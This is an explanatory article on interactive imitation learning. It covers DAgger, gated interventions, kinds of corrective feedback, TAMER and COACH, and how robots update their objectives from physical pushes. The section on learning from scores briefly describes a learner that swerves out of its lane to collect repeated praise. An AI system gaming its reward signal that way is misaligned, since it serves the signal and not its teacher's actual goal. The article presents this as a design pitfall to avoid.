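# Corrective feedback in interactive imitation learning: what a teacher can tell a learner, and how reliably

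## What is interactive imitation learning?

Interactive imitation learning is a way of training a machine to do a task that takes many steps, such as driving a car or putting away dishes. The machine attempts the task while a teacher watches and corrects it, then trains on the corrections and tries again. Celemin, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics*, define the field by the teacher's involvement throughout the learning process. In the older kind of imitation learning, the teacher records some demonstrations before training starts and takes no further part.

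The *learner* is the system being trained. The *teacher* is usually a person, at least in robotics, but Celemin and colleagues also allow for a planner (a program that searches ahead for good actions) or a controller that needs too much computation for everyday use. A larger model can also teach a smaller one. In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026), a language model with 30 billion parameters corrected models with 4 and 8 billion as they tried to fix bugs in real software.

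### A steering policy with two parameters

Take a car that has to keep to the middle of its lane. Its *state* is what the learner has to go on at a given moment, here two numbers: s1, how far the car sits to the left of the middle, and s2, how far its nose points to the left of the road. The *action* a is how far to turn the wheel to the right. A *policy* is the rule that picks an action in each state, and a very simple one is a weighted sum:

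a = θ1·s1 + θ2·s2

The weights θ1 and θ2 are the *parameters*, the numbers that training changes. Suppose training has so far produced θ = (0.5, 0) and the car is in state s = (2, 1). The policy outputs 0.5 × 2 + 0 × 1 = 1.0, but the right action is 1.5. The car turns back towards the middle too gently because the policy gives no weight to which way the car is pointing.

A *loss* measures how wrong the output is. With squared error, the loss here is (1.0 − 1.5)² = 0.25. The *gradient* of the loss lists how fast the loss changes as each parameter increases slightly. Raising θ1 by 0.01 increases the output to 1.02 and reduces the loss by about 0.02, while raising θ2 by the same amount reduces the loss by about 0.01. The gradient is therefore (−2, −1), and a training algorithm that moves against it will raise both parameters, θ1 twice as fast as θ2.

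In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) trained a policy hardly more elaborate than this one to steer a kart in a racing game. It used the same kind of weighted sum, taken over the colour values of a shrunken screen image. A neural network can have billions of parameters instead of two, but loss and gradient still mean the same thing.

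### Behaviour cloning and compounding error

The simplest way to set the parameters θ is *behaviour cloning*. The teacher does the task, a recorder stores each state with the action the teacher took in it, and the training algorithm adjusts θ until the policy's outputs match the recorded actions. The method is still widely used. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026, *Physical AI*) describe its weakness in their survey of robot learning: the recordings cover the states the teacher reached but miss those the learner's own errors lead to. A policy can therefore match the recordings closely and still fail when it is in control.

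The policy θ = (0.5, 0), for example, steers by the car's offset and ignores its heading, so the car returns to the middle of the lane still pointing across it and swings out on the other side. A good driver is rarely in that position, so the recordings contain almost nothing about how to recover from it. The next action is therefore likely to be worse than the last, and the car ends up in an even less familiar state. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) uses the statistical term *covariate shift* for the mismatch between the states in training and the states in use. The resulting accumulation of mistakes is called *compounding error*. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) traces the problem back to Pomerleau's work of 1988, at the start of imitation learning.

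A theorem that Ross and Bagnell published in 2010 bounds the damage. Suppose a task takes T steps, each step carries a penalty of at most 1, and the learner's policy disagrees with the teacher in a fraction ε of the states the teacher visits. Then the learner's total penalty can exceed the teacher's by at most T²ε. This is because the learner has T chances to make a mistake, each with a probability of about ε, and after a mistake it may do badly on all the remaining steps, of which there can be nearly T. For T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the bound is 10; for a task twice as long, it is 40. In some problems the excess penalty does grow in proportion to T².

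More recordings of the same kind help little. In the kart game, Ross and colleagues found that cloning did not improve as the human player recorded more laps, because the laps were nearly all alike. They saw the same in *Super Mario Bros.*, where the teacher was a planner with full access to the game's internals. The planner always jumped over obstacles from some distance away, so its recordings never showed how to get past an obstacle from right up against it. The learner sometimes ended up in that position and got stuck.

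### DAgger

To remedy this, Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), an algorithm that runs in rounds. Most later work on interactive imitation builds on it.

1. The learner acts, and a recorder stores the states it reaches. (In the first round, when there is no policy worth running, the teacher usually acts instead.)
2. The teacher labels those states: for each one, it supplies the action that it would have taken there.
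3. The new pairs of state and label join the pairs from all earlier rounds.
4. The training algorithm fits a new policy to the whole collection, and the next round begins with that policy.

If the car wanders into the state (2, 1), the teacher's label is 1.5, and this state and label go into the data even though no good driver would have been there. The learner's own action of 1.0 only moves the car to its next state. Researchers call such data *on-policy* because it comes from states that the current learner reaches. After the last round, we keep the policy that does best on a validation test.

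Optionally, at each step, the teacher's action controls the wheels instead of the learner's with probability β, which shrinks from round to round. This keeps the early, poor policies from filling the data with states that a better policy will never reach.

In the kart game, each round was one lap and produced about 1,000 labelled states. After 5 rounds the kart almost never fell off the track, and after 15 it never did. Li and colleagues also used the method to train an 8-billion-parameter language model. It resolved 29.8% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairs to real software, 3.6 percentage points more than with the strongest of the other training methods they tried.

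For DAgger, Ross and colleagues proved that the learner's total cost exceeds the teacher's by at most about uTε, plus a constant, so the bound grows linearly with T instead of quadratically. Here ε is the error of the best available policy on the states that the learners visited over all the rounds, and u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the cost of the rest of the task if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. With u = 5 and, as before, T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the main term is 0.5, and doubling the length of the task raises it to 1.

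This result depends on three conditions. First, mistakes must be recoverable, as when a car drifts within its lane, so that u stays small however long the task is. If one wrong action can ruin everything that follows, as when a car is beside a cliff, u is as large as T and the bound is quadratic again. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) cites a 2020 proof that in the worst case no amount of querying the teacher avoids this. Second, some policy the learner can represent must do well on all the visited states together, or ε is large. Third, the training algorithm must be *no-regret*, meaning that over many rounds its average loss approaches that of the best single policy in hindsight. Ross and colleagues get this from a strongly convex loss, which is bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. The weighted sum can have such a loss, but neural networks in general do not, so for them the theorem is only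 a guide.

### How much of the advantage is real

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that much of the quadratic growth in cloning's error came from how earlier analyses scored the learner. When cloning minimises the logarithmic loss, which heavily penalises the learner for giving the teacher's action a low probability, its error also grows only linearly with T. This holds if the teacher always acts the same way in the same state, the learner's class of policies includes the teacher's, and one set of parameters serves every time step. Under those conditions, no interactive method does better in general when the amount of data is measured in whole demonstrations.

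That would leave little reason to keep a teacher available, but each of the conditions can fail. The proof requires the learner to match the teacher's action exactly most of the time, which is feasible when choosing among words or buttons but not when setting a steering angle. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, constructed control problems in which a smooth, deterministic policy learned from recordings alone makes errors that grow exponentially with the length of the task, even though disturbances in those systems die out by themselves. These are worst cases, and Foster and colleagues saw no such growth when they used behavior cloning on a simulated walking robot. Policies that commit to several actions at a time can also avoid the problem without interaction, as can demonstrations that spread widely enough around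 the usual path. DART, a 2017 method described in *Is Online Interaction Necessary for Recovery?* (2026), aims for such a spread by disturbing the teacher's actions during recording, so that the demonstrations include the teacher's recoveries.

The comparison with cloning also depends on what is counted. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, counted labelled states, where Foster and colleagues had counted demonstrations. They proved that a learner which asks about one state per round needs fewer labels than cloning when mistakes are easy to recover from. On several simulated robot tasks, it matched or beat cloning with half the labels. The saving disappears if a label given on request takes the teacher far more effort than a recorded one.

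*Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) models a teacher whose every action has some fixed chance of being noise. To do as well as the same teacher without the noise, a learner that has only recordings needs a number of demonstrations that grows exponentially with the length of the task. If it can query the teacher in the states the learner itself reaches, the number grows only polynomially. The main result makes the generous assumption that the learner knows how the noise behaves. Even so, this seems a better argument for interaction than the original one, because few human teachers are free of noise.

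### Who decides when the teacher steps in

DAgger requires a label from the teacher for every state the learner reaches. Welte and Rayyes (2025), in *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation*, observe that the teacher was usually a program, since the work would be too much for a person. Interactive training can still be slow when the teacher is a program. In *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation* (2026), which used optimisation solvers as teachers, it more than doubled the training time with one of the solvers.

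Besides the workload, human teachers have trouble giving good labels. The kart policy made five decisions a second, so a person can label a lap only by steering along with it, using a wheel that may not control the kart. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) explains why this produces bad labels. People steer by watching how the vehicle responds. If the learner has full control, the vehicle doesn't respond to the teacher at all. If control switches randomly between teacher and learner, as it does under β, the wheel seems to lag, the teacher over-corrects, and the over-corrections are recorded as correct labels.

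In their *human-gated* alternative, the learner drives until the person judges that the car is getting into danger. The person then takes sole control until the car is safe again. This takeover is called an *intervention*, and only the actions during interventions become labels. Kelly and colleagues tested the method on a two-lane road with stationary cars to weave between. In simulation, the human-gated policy learned faster and more steadily than either DAgger or cloning. DAgger became erratic in its later rounds, as β fell and the learner got more of the control, and they suspect that the human labels had deteriorated. On a real car with simulated obstacles, the human-gated policy never collided or left the road. DAgger collided once and left the road once, while cloning collided once and left the road six times. Kelly and colleagues say this was too little driving to support firm conclusions.

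Human gating needs someone who watches constantly and reacts quickly, and it leaves gaps in the data. People tend to step in when progress stalls, as eight participants did while supervising a simulated robot in *Q-OIL* (2026). They may not react if the learner turns the wheel to 1.0 when it should be 1.5, and then the state (2, 1) never gets its label. Welte and Rayyes add that a learner trained only on interventions learns how to recover from trouble but not how to avoid it. Intervention Weighted Regression (2020) addresses this by also keeping data from the learner's unassisted driving and training on equal shares of the two.

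In *robot-gated* methods, the learner's software decides when to call for help, so the person can do something else in the meantime. ThriftyDAgger, which Gao and colleagues take as their example, sends a request when a state looks new or risky. It measures newness by training several versions of the policy and checking how much their actions disagree, and it measures risk by estimating the chance of finishing the task. The method depends on the accuracy of both estimates. If every version of the steering policy wrongly outputs 1.0 in the state (2, 1), they agree perfectly, and the disagreement test misses the error. *UniIntervene++* (October 2026) reduces the person's role further. It uses a second learned agent to decide when to intervene, what corrective action to take and when to give back control, and keeps the human as a safety backstop.

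## What forms can a correction take?

In DAgger and the methods that followed it, a correction is the action the learner should have taken, such as turning the wheel to 1.5. A teacher could also say "steer more", give the attempt a low mark, or pick the better of two attempts. Most of these forms can be classified by what the feedback is about and whether it is *absolute*, like "1.5", or *relative* to something the learner did, like "more than that". The feedback can be about the learner's parameters, the training objective, the action just taken, the state the learner should reach next, or a whole *trajectory*, the sequence of states and actions in an attempt.

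Celemin and colleagues sort feedback into four groups by whether it shows how to do the task or judges how well the learner did it, and by whether it is absolute or relative. Feedback that shows how to do the task includes *corrective demonstrations*, which are absolute and include the interventions of human-gated training, and *relative corrections*. Judgments include *scores*, which they class as absolute, and *preferences*, which are relative. The scheme does not cover direct changes by the teacher to a parameter or the objective.

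### One steering error, reported six ways

In state (2, 1), the learner with parameters θ = (0.5, 0) turned the wheel to 1.0, but the right action was 1.5. The table lists six ways to report this error, assuming that the teacher is right and that steering gets steadily worse as the angle moves away from the best one in either direction.

| The teacher's report | Form | What the learner can rule out | What remains unknown |
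|---|---|---|---|
| "Use 1.5" | Absolute correction | Every other action in this state | Which parameters to change |
| "Steer more" | Relative correction | 1.0 and anything less | How much more |
| "That was bad" | Score | 1.0 | Whether to steer more or less, and by how much |
| "1.2 is better than 1.0" | Preference | 1.0 and anything less | Whether 1.2 is nearly right or still far off |
| "Raise θ1" | Parameter-level correction | Leaving θ1 at 0.5 or lowering it | How far to raise it, and whether θ2 is also wrong |
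| "You're ignoring which way the car points" | Advice in words | Leaving θ2 at 0 | How much weight the heading should get |

Even the correction "use 1.5" doesn't determine the policy's parameters. Both (0.75, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) output 1.5 in this state, but their outputs differ in other states. In state (2, −1), for example, where the car is still to the left of the middle but already points back towards it, the first policy turns the wheel to 1.5 and the second to 0.5. The learner needs corrections in other states to tell the two apart.

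The correction "Raise θ1" applies to every state at once. It is poor advice here because raising θ1 to 0.75 fixes the output in (2, 1) without making the policy any more responsive to the car's heading. The sentence about heading identifies the fault, but a learner can use it only if something connects the words to θ2.

The teacher can also correct the objective ("being straight matters more than being centred") or the next state ("the nose should be straighter a moment from now"). Next-state corrections suit robot arms, because a person can easily see where the hand should go but not which joints should turn. The learner then needs a model of its own movements to work out which action leads to that state. Celemin and colleagues describe one such method, TIPS, which reduced the teachers' workload in a user study with simulated tasks.

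### Information and expertise

Celemin and colleagues argue that the most informative forms of correction also require the most expertise. To give a corrective demonstration, the teacher must know the right action. A relative correction requires only a sense of what a change would do, for instance that pressing the brake harder slows the car. To give a score, the teacher must judge each part of the behaviour but need not know what would have been better. Almost anyone who understands the goal can say which of two attempts came closer to it.

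The drawback of a preference is that the learner must work out what made the difference. If the teacher prefers one drive of 100 steps to another, the learner gets one bit of information about 200 steering decisions, with no indication of which ones mattered.

This ranking comes from reasoning about what each form requires of a person, and it holds only for typical cases. How informative a score is depends on the number of possible actions. If the learner can only turn left or right, "that was bad" identifies the correct action as surely as a demonstration would, but if it has a thousand options, the same score eliminates only one. Relative corrections such as "more" and "less" make sense only when actions lie on a scale.

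A teacher can also know what to change without being able to do the task. Celemin and colleagues cite experiments in which people who could not balance a simulated bicycle by remote control used relative corrections to teach a learner to balance it.

The forms also differ in how easily a teacher can undo a mistake. After a wrong action label, the teacher can supply the right one, and enough correct labels will outweigh the error. According to the survey, a mistaken punishment is harder to reverse because the learner stops choosing a good action, and the teacher can't use a later score to tell it directly to return to that action.

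### Formal definitions

*From Action Labels to Sets* (Li, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues, 2026) represents every action-level correction as a pair consisting of the learner's action and the action that the teacher's feedback implies. For an absolute correction, the second action is the teacher's, so the steering example gives (1.0, 1.5).

A relative correction is a *unit vector* h, an arrow of length 1 that gives a direction and no distance. With only a steering wheel to control, h is +1 for "more" or −1 for "less". With a wheel and a brake, "steer more, brake the same" is (1, 0). The implied action is the learner's action plus a small step e in that direction:

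teacher's action = learner's action + e·h

With e = 0.1, "steer more" becomes the pair (1.0, 1.1). The teacher never specified 1.1, so treating it as the target would teach the wrong angle. CLIC therefore treats the pair as a set of actions that are still possible. The simplest such set contains every action at least as close to 1.1 as to 1.0, or 1.05 and above. If the learner next tries 1.7 and the teacher says "less", the pair (1.7, 1.6) rules out everything above 1.65, and the two corrections together leave the range from 1.05 to 1.65. The step has to be small so that a correction doesn't exclude the best angle, as the first one would have if that angle had been 1.03.

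With more than one control, this kind of set is very loose. "Steer more, brake the same" would leave half of all combinations, including many with far too much braking. CLIC can narrow the set to a cone around the stated direction, and the designer chooses the cone's width based on how much they trust the teacher's sense of direction. For absolute corrections, it can instead keep a ball around the teacher's action. In the steering example, a ball of radius 0.4 would leave 1.1 to 1.9. A radius of zero gives the ordinary label, which allows only 1.5.

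For whole trajectories, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, define a correction as a change Δξ to the trajectory ξ that makes it better:

ξ + Δξ ≻ ξ

The symbol ≻ means "is preferred to". This kind of correction requires less of the teacher than DAgger does, because the corrected trajectory only has to improve on the original. A drive that used 1.2 where the learner used 1.0 would qualify. The correction is therefore a kind of preference, and Metz and colleagues train on it as one. They define a description, their nearest equivalent to advice in words, as a value attached to a set of states and actions with shared features. For example, "steering gently while the nose points outwards" might have a value of −3.

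The boundaries between the groups depend partly on how the learner uses the feedback. When a person pushes a robot arm onto a different path, some methods in the survey by Celemin and colleagues treat the push as a relative correction to the movement, while others treat it as a preference for the new path over the planned one.

### Learning from scores

A learner can learn the wrong behavior if it treats human scores as the reward in *reinforcement learning*, where a learner tries actions and seeks the largest total reward over time. For example, if the teacher praises the car each time it returns to the middle of the lane, the learner can collect more praise by swerving out and returning again.

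TAMER, a framework that dates from 2008, avoids this by not adding scores up. Knox and Stone, in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, a 2009 account of it, aim at teachers who know the task but may have no expertise in programming or AI. TAMER works as follows:

1. The learner acts, and the teacher gives positive or negative scores.
2. People react late, so when decisions come quickly the software spreads each score over the actions of the recent past, typically those from 0.2 to 0.8 seconds earlier.
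3. A model learns to predict the score that the teacher would give to each action in each state.
4. The learner takes the action with the highest predicted score and ignores any scores that might follow.

Ignoring the future is reasonable here if the teacher has already considered an action's consequences when scoring it, though it would be a serious fault with ordinary rewards. A later version with a deep neural network learned an Atari game from 15 minutes of human scoring.

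TAMER assumes that the same action in the same state deserves the same score throughout training. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* by asking online participants to train a virtual dog to walk to a goal quickly without crossing green squares. After every step, participants moved a slider between −50 (punishment) and +50 (praise). In the first two rounds the dog's behaviour was bad, alright or good, depending on the group. In the third round every dog took the same "alright" route, which avoided the green squares but was longer than necessary.

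The first step of the third round was identical for everyone. Participants whose dog had been bad gave it 9.8 on average, those with an alright dog gave −18.3, and those with a good dog gave −10.8. People scored the step relative to what they had come to expect of the dog, which is hard to reconcile with the survey's four groups, where scores count as absolute feedback.

It is also a practical problem for TAMER. MacGlashan and colleagues trained a small wheeled robot to stay still when it saw a ball, using many rapid rewards, and to move forward when it saw only a cylinder. When the robot saw both objects, it correctly stayed still. The trainer then gave it one reward for staying, and it drove forward. That single reward was smaller than the model predicted for staying, so it lowered the prediction below the one for moving and made the robot less likely to stay.

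### The two methods called COACH

MacGlashan and colleagues proposed instead to read a score as an estimate of the *advantage*, which measures how much better an action is than the learner's current behaviour:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q(s, a) is how well things will go if the learner takes action a in state s and then follows its current policy. V(s) is the average of Q over the actions the policy might choose in that state. Suppose steering angles of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 have Q-values of 2, 5 and 8. For a learner that almost always chooses 0.5, an attempt at 1.0 has an advantage of about +3 and deserves praise. Once the learner almost always chooses 1.5, the same attempt has an advantage of about −3.

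Their algorithm, Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans or COACH, applies to policies that give each action a probability. After a score f for action a, the parameters change by

Δθ = α · f · ∇θ log π(a | s)

where π(a | s) is the probability of the action, ∇θ log π(a | s) is the direction in parameter space that raises it fastest, and α sets the size of the step. A positive score makes the action more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and zero changes nothing. A weak reward can therefore never count against an action, as it did in TAMER.

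The dog experiment only partly supports this reading. A dog that repeats its usual alright behaviour does no better or worse than its policy, so its step has an advantage of zero. Participants nevertheless gave it −18.3, perhaps because they expected the dog to have learned from the earlier rounds. The result is good evidence that scores depend on the learner's policy, but weaker evidence that they equal the advantage.

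On the wheeled robot, COACH learned five behaviours, each in under two minutes. TAMER learned the three simple ones but failed at the two that the trainer built up from simpler parts. The trainer was one of the researchers and chose strategies that COACH was designed to exploit, so these results are weak evidence of how an ordinary user would fare.

The "convergent" in COACH's name also needs qualifying. MacGlashan and colleagues showed that the basic update reaches a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves, if the scores are advantages. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) found in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* that COACH can behave sub-optimally under three kinds of feedback, including advantages. They proved convergence for a modified version, E-COACH.

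An older method, Corrective Advice Communicated by Humans, is also called COACH. The teacher gives relative corrections, and a preset constant determines how far each one moves the action. *Continuous Control for High-Dimensional State Spaces* (2019) describes it as learning a policy directly, without a reward or an estimate of future value. The two methods are easy to confuse because both can take +1 or −1 from a button, but +1 means "increase the action" in the corrective COACH and "do that again" in the score-based COACH. Both also have versions that use deep neural networks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) presents a score-based version that accepts scores of −1, 0 and 1.

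### What silence means

Teachers often give no feedback at all. In human-gated driving, if the person does not take the wheel, the driving is usually assumed to be good enough. Expert Intervention Learning, a 2020 method that Celemin and colleagues describe, makes this assumption explicit by training on the moments when the teacher chose not to intervene as well as on the interventions. But the assumption can be wrong, because the teacher may have looked away.

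When a teacher gives scores, silence can even mean disapproval. Dog trainers often reward good behaviour and ignore the rest, so the dog learns from a withheld treat that it did something wrong. *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* (Loftin, Peng and colleagues, 2015) models this with three numbers: how often the teacher misjudges an action, how often the teacher stays silent after judging an action correct, and how often the teacher stays silent after judging one wrong.

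Suppose a teacher misjudges 5% of actions and stays silent after 10% of those judged correct and 90% of those judged wrong. The chance of silence is then

- after a correct action: 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.14
- after a wrong action: 0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.86

Silence is about six times as likely after a wrong action as after a right one, so the learner should treat it as a mild punishment. If the teacher instead punishes errors and ignores successes, the numbers swap and the learner should treat silence as praise. If silence is equally likely after right and wrong actions, it carries no information.

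Loftin and colleagues had volunteers train a cartoon dog to chase away rats. In 125 of 227 sessions, the trainer mostly rewarded correct actions and ignored wrong ones. In 93, the trainer usually rewarded correct actions and punished wrong ones. Another 6 sessions relied mainly on punishment, and in 3 the trainer seldom responded to anything. The researchers had recruited partly from dog-training communities, which probably inflated the number of reward-focused sessions. Among paid online workers, trainers used both reward and punishment in about 86% of the sessions analysed, and reward-focused sessions were the second most common.

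The learner is not given the trainer's strategy in advance, so one algorithm infers it. In states where explicit scores have already established the right action, the algorithm checks whether the trainer tends to go silent after right or wrong choices, then uses the result to interpret silence in other states. In a study where most trainers were reward-focused, this learner reached a fully correct policy in significantly fewer steps than one that ignored silence.

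Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015) interpreted silence differently in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*. Their 26 participants judged recorded moves in a Pac-Man game and were silent 30% of the time on average. The learner did better when it treated silence as "good" than as "bad", even with participants who had been told that silence would count as bad. This may be due more to the recordings than to the teachers, because the recorded moves were better than random and labelling every move good also worked better than labelling every move bad.

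Silence also becomes more common as training goes on. In *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020), trainers gave more feedback early on and far less later. The advantage account predicts this decline, since a learner that has adopted the right action leaves nothing to praise. Tired trainers would produce the same pattern, as MacGlashan and colleagues acknowledge. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) mentions one method that allows for inattentive trainers. A deliberate mistake by the learner might help distinguish the two explanations, because an attentive teacher should react to it. Loftin and colleagues cite earlier research in which a learner's mistakes did bring more feedback.

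## Can a teacher correct the learner's parameters?

Telling the car's learner to raise θ2 would have been good advice, unlike telling it to raise θ1. The steering policy has only two parameters, and θ2 sets how much the car's heading counts, so a teacher who sees the car swing across its lane can work out which one is too low. Parameter-level correction makes sense when there are few parameters and a person can connect each one to something visible in the behaviour.

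A teacher can often correct a robot arm's parameters, because engineers tend to describe what the arm should achieve with a short list of *features*, such as how upright it holds a cup or how close it stays to the table. The parameters are the weights of these features in the arm's objective. The teacher doesn't have to name a weight, since a push on the arm can show which one is wrong.

### From a push to new weights

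Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, score a trajectory ξ by

R(ξ) = w·Φ(ξ)

Φ(ξ) lists the total of each feature along the trajectory and w lists the weights. The dot means that we multiply matching entries and add up the results. The robot plans the trajectory with the highest score and follows it with a springy controller that gives way when someone pushes. Normally, such a robot returns to its planned path as soon as the person lets go. Losey and colleagues instead treat the push as evidence that the weights are wrong, and update them as follows:

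1. The software spreads the push smoothly over the planned trajectory ξr, keeping the start and end fixed. The bent trajectory, ξh, stands for what the person wanted.
2. It assumes that people tend to push towards trajectories that score higher under their own weights. After some approximation, the log-probability of the push under weights w is w·Φ(ξh) − w·Φ(ξr), plus a term that doesn't depend on w.
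3. It looks for the weights that make the push most probable, with a penalty for moving far from the old ones. It therefore maximises w·[Φ(ξh) − Φ(ξr)] − |w − old w|² / 2α.
4. At the maximum the gradient is zero, so Φ(ξh) − Φ(ξr) = (w − old w) / α. Rearranging gives the update:

new w = old w + α[Φ(ξh) − Φ(ξr)]

5. The robot plans a new trajectory with the new weights and carries on with the task.

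Suppose the two features are closeness to the table and uprightness of the cup. The planned trajectory has feature values (0.2, 0.9), and a downward push changes them to (0.6, 0.8). With old weights of (0, 0.5) and α = 0.5, the new weights are (0.2, 0.45). Because closeness to the table now has a positive weight, the robot will favor staying low for the rest of the task, including over a second table that the person never mentioned. A robot that only adopted the changed trajectory would have learned nothing about the second table. In a simulation where the arm had to keep coffee away from a laptop, the learning robot avoided the laptop by itself after four corrections, while a robot that only changed its path needed more corrections and more effort.

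Losey and colleagues tested the method with ten people and a seven-jointed arm that carried a cup. The arm began each task with a wrong objective, which made it tilt the cup, hold it too high or carry it over a laptop. The researchers chose the right objective themselves and showed each participant the path it implied. Participants used significantly less force and spent less time in contact with the learning robot than with a springy robot that did not learn, and the learning robot's path was closer to the desired one. They rated how well it understood them at 5.1 out of 7, against 1.7 for the other robot. They found it no more predictable, and one said that after a hard push it sometimes seemed to "fall into another mode". The comparison robot was easy to beat because it could not learn. All ten participants had technical backgrounds, and each task had only one unknown weight.

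### Coactive learning

Search engines can use almost the same update. In *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning* (2012), Shivaswamy and Joachims consider a learner that shows a list of results A, B, C, D and sees the user click on B and D. The list B, D, A, C would probably have suited the user better, though an even better one may exist. They call this arrangement *coactive learning*: the user returns an improvement on the learner's answer, which need not be the best answer. If x is the query, y the learner's answer and ȳ the improved one, the update is

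new w = old w + φ(x, ȳ) − φ(x, y)

where φ lists the features of an answer to a query. The algorithm is called the *preference perceptron* because it resembles the perceptron, a classic method for training a classifier. The classic version needs the correct answer after each mistake, while this one needs only a better answer. The robot's rule is the same, apart from the step size α, if ξh is the planned trajectory with one point corrected.

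Shivaswamy and Joachims proved how quickly such a learner improves. Its *regret* in a round is how much worse its answer was, for the user, than the best one. Assume that the value of an answer to the user is w\*·φ for some unknown weights w\*, that φ never has a length above B, and that each improved answer closes at least a fraction κ of the gap between the learner's answer and the best. After T rounds,

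average regret ≤ 2B|w\*| / (κ√T)

With B and |w\*| both equal to 1 and a user who always closes half the gap, the bound is 0.4 after 100 rounds and 0.04 after 10,000. The learner doesn't need to know κ. If some answers fall short of the promised improvement, the bound grows by the average shortfall divided by κ.

The proof compares the length of w with w·w\*. The learner always shows the answer that w currently scores highest, so w never scores the improved answer higher. Each update therefore adds at most 4B² to the squared length of w, and after T rounds w is at most 2B√T long. Each update also raises w·w\* by the amount the user gained from the improvement. Since w·w\* can't exceed the product of the two lengths, the user's total gain is at most 2B√T|w\*|. The total regret is at most 1/κ times that gain, and dividing by T gives the bound. In general, no algorithm can beat the 1/√T rate,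 even if the user always returns the best answer.

People seem able to give this kind of feedback without trying. In a study of 16 students using Google, independent assessors judged the ranking inferred from the students' clicks to be better than the original on about 60% of queries and worse on about 10%. The theorem may not cover robot arms, because its proof requires the learner to find the highest-scoring option every time, and the arm's planner searches only for a trajectory that no small change improves.

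The theorem also illustrates a more general fact about training. As Shivaswamy and Joachims explain in *Coactive Learning* (2015), an algorithm that moves parameters downhill can replace the exact gradient with any vector that, on average, makes an angle of less than 90° with it. A teacher's correction can therefore be useful even if it is quite crude.

### Unintended corrections

In the cup example, the push also lowered the weight on uprightness from 0.5 to 0.45. The person only wanted the cup nearer the table, but it is hard to push an arm with seven joints downwards without tilting the cup. The robot also learned from the tilt, so the person may have to push again to correct this change.

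Losey and colleagues address this by having the robot change only the weight of the feature that the push altered most, here closeness to the table, so the new weights are (0.2, 0.5). They assume that someone who wants to change a single weight will try to push the arm towards the path it would have planned with that weight changed. To identify that weight properly, the robot would have to calculate how changing each weight would alter its plan, which takes too long while someone is holding the arm. The rule instead assumes that each weight mainly affects its own feature. It also needs all features to be on a common scale so that the robot can compare how much the push altered each one.

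A simulated person who tended to pull the arm towards their body by accident had to correct the robot at 5.24 time steps on average when it updated all its weights at once, and at 3.56 when it updated one at a time. Losey and colleagues then ran a study with twelve people, eleven of them with technical backgrounds. Each person used both update rules on two tasks, one where only the table weight was wrong and one where both the table and cup weights were wrong.

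When both weights were wrong, updating one at a time produced final weights that were significantly closer to the true ones. When only the table weight was wrong, the one-at-a-time rule was better than the all-at-once rule at leaving the cup's angle alone, but worse at learning the right height. It may have learned height less well because it discarded part of what people meant whenever a push happened to tilt the cup more than lower it. In both tasks, the rule caused fewer updates in the wrong direction, and participants reported less need to undo things. It did not significantly reduce how hard or how long they pushed. The researchers had told participants which rule the robot was using, so the ratings may partly reflect their expectations.

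Some corrections make sense only together. Li, Canberk and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections*, describe two robot arms carrying a bag of groceries. A person can hold only one arm at a time, and moving it away from an obstacle brings it closer to the other arm. A robot that learns from this push alone infers that the person wants the bag squeezed. Their method uses the whole sequence of pushes so far. For each candidate set of objective weights, it compares that sequence with the best possible one of the same length, based on how well each serves the objective and how much effort it takes. In experiments with people, online and in person, this worked better than learning from each push separately or from the final trajectory alone.

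### Correcting the list of features

Pushing the arm can't teach it to avoid laptops if "distance to the laptop" isn't one of its features. Two papers from October 2026 describe ways for the teacher to correct the list of features.

*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) presents FLEX, which uses spoken-style corrections such as "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" A language model adds a feature if one is missing, broadens a feature if the person's reason seems to cover more cases (from laptops to all electronics), and removes features that no longer matter. Demonstrations then set the weights. In seven small navigation problems, FLEX scored between 0.91 and 1.00 on a scale where 1 is the best possible behaviour, while a method that could only add features scored as low as 0.59. Twelve participants who typed corrections for a simulated arm rated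 FLEX significantly better than the add-only method at understanding what they meant. FLEX uses words only to decide which features matter, so telling it to "stay even further away from the laptop" does not increase the weight.

In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026), Ngui, McBeth and Amato have the teacher move the objects while the robot's motion stays the same. When a person drags a robot arm away from a laptop, the arm may also move away from the edge of the table and from a nearby cup, and its path gets longer. Any of these changes could be the reason for the correction. If the robot instead repeats the same motion while the person moves the laptop out of the way, only the laptop can explain the correction. The teacher provides a series of such edits, from a scene where the problem is severe to one where it is gone, and a neural network learns a feature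 whose value falls along the series.

The test scene had a cup beside a laptop, and the arm only had to avoid the laptop. None of the models could learn from arm movements which object to avoid. With environment edits, a model whose input was the arm's position relative to each object learned roughly the right feature, but two more flexible models marked far too large an area as forbidden. The researchers made all the edits themselves and have not yet studied what ordinary users would do. The method also learns only the feature so far, not its weight.

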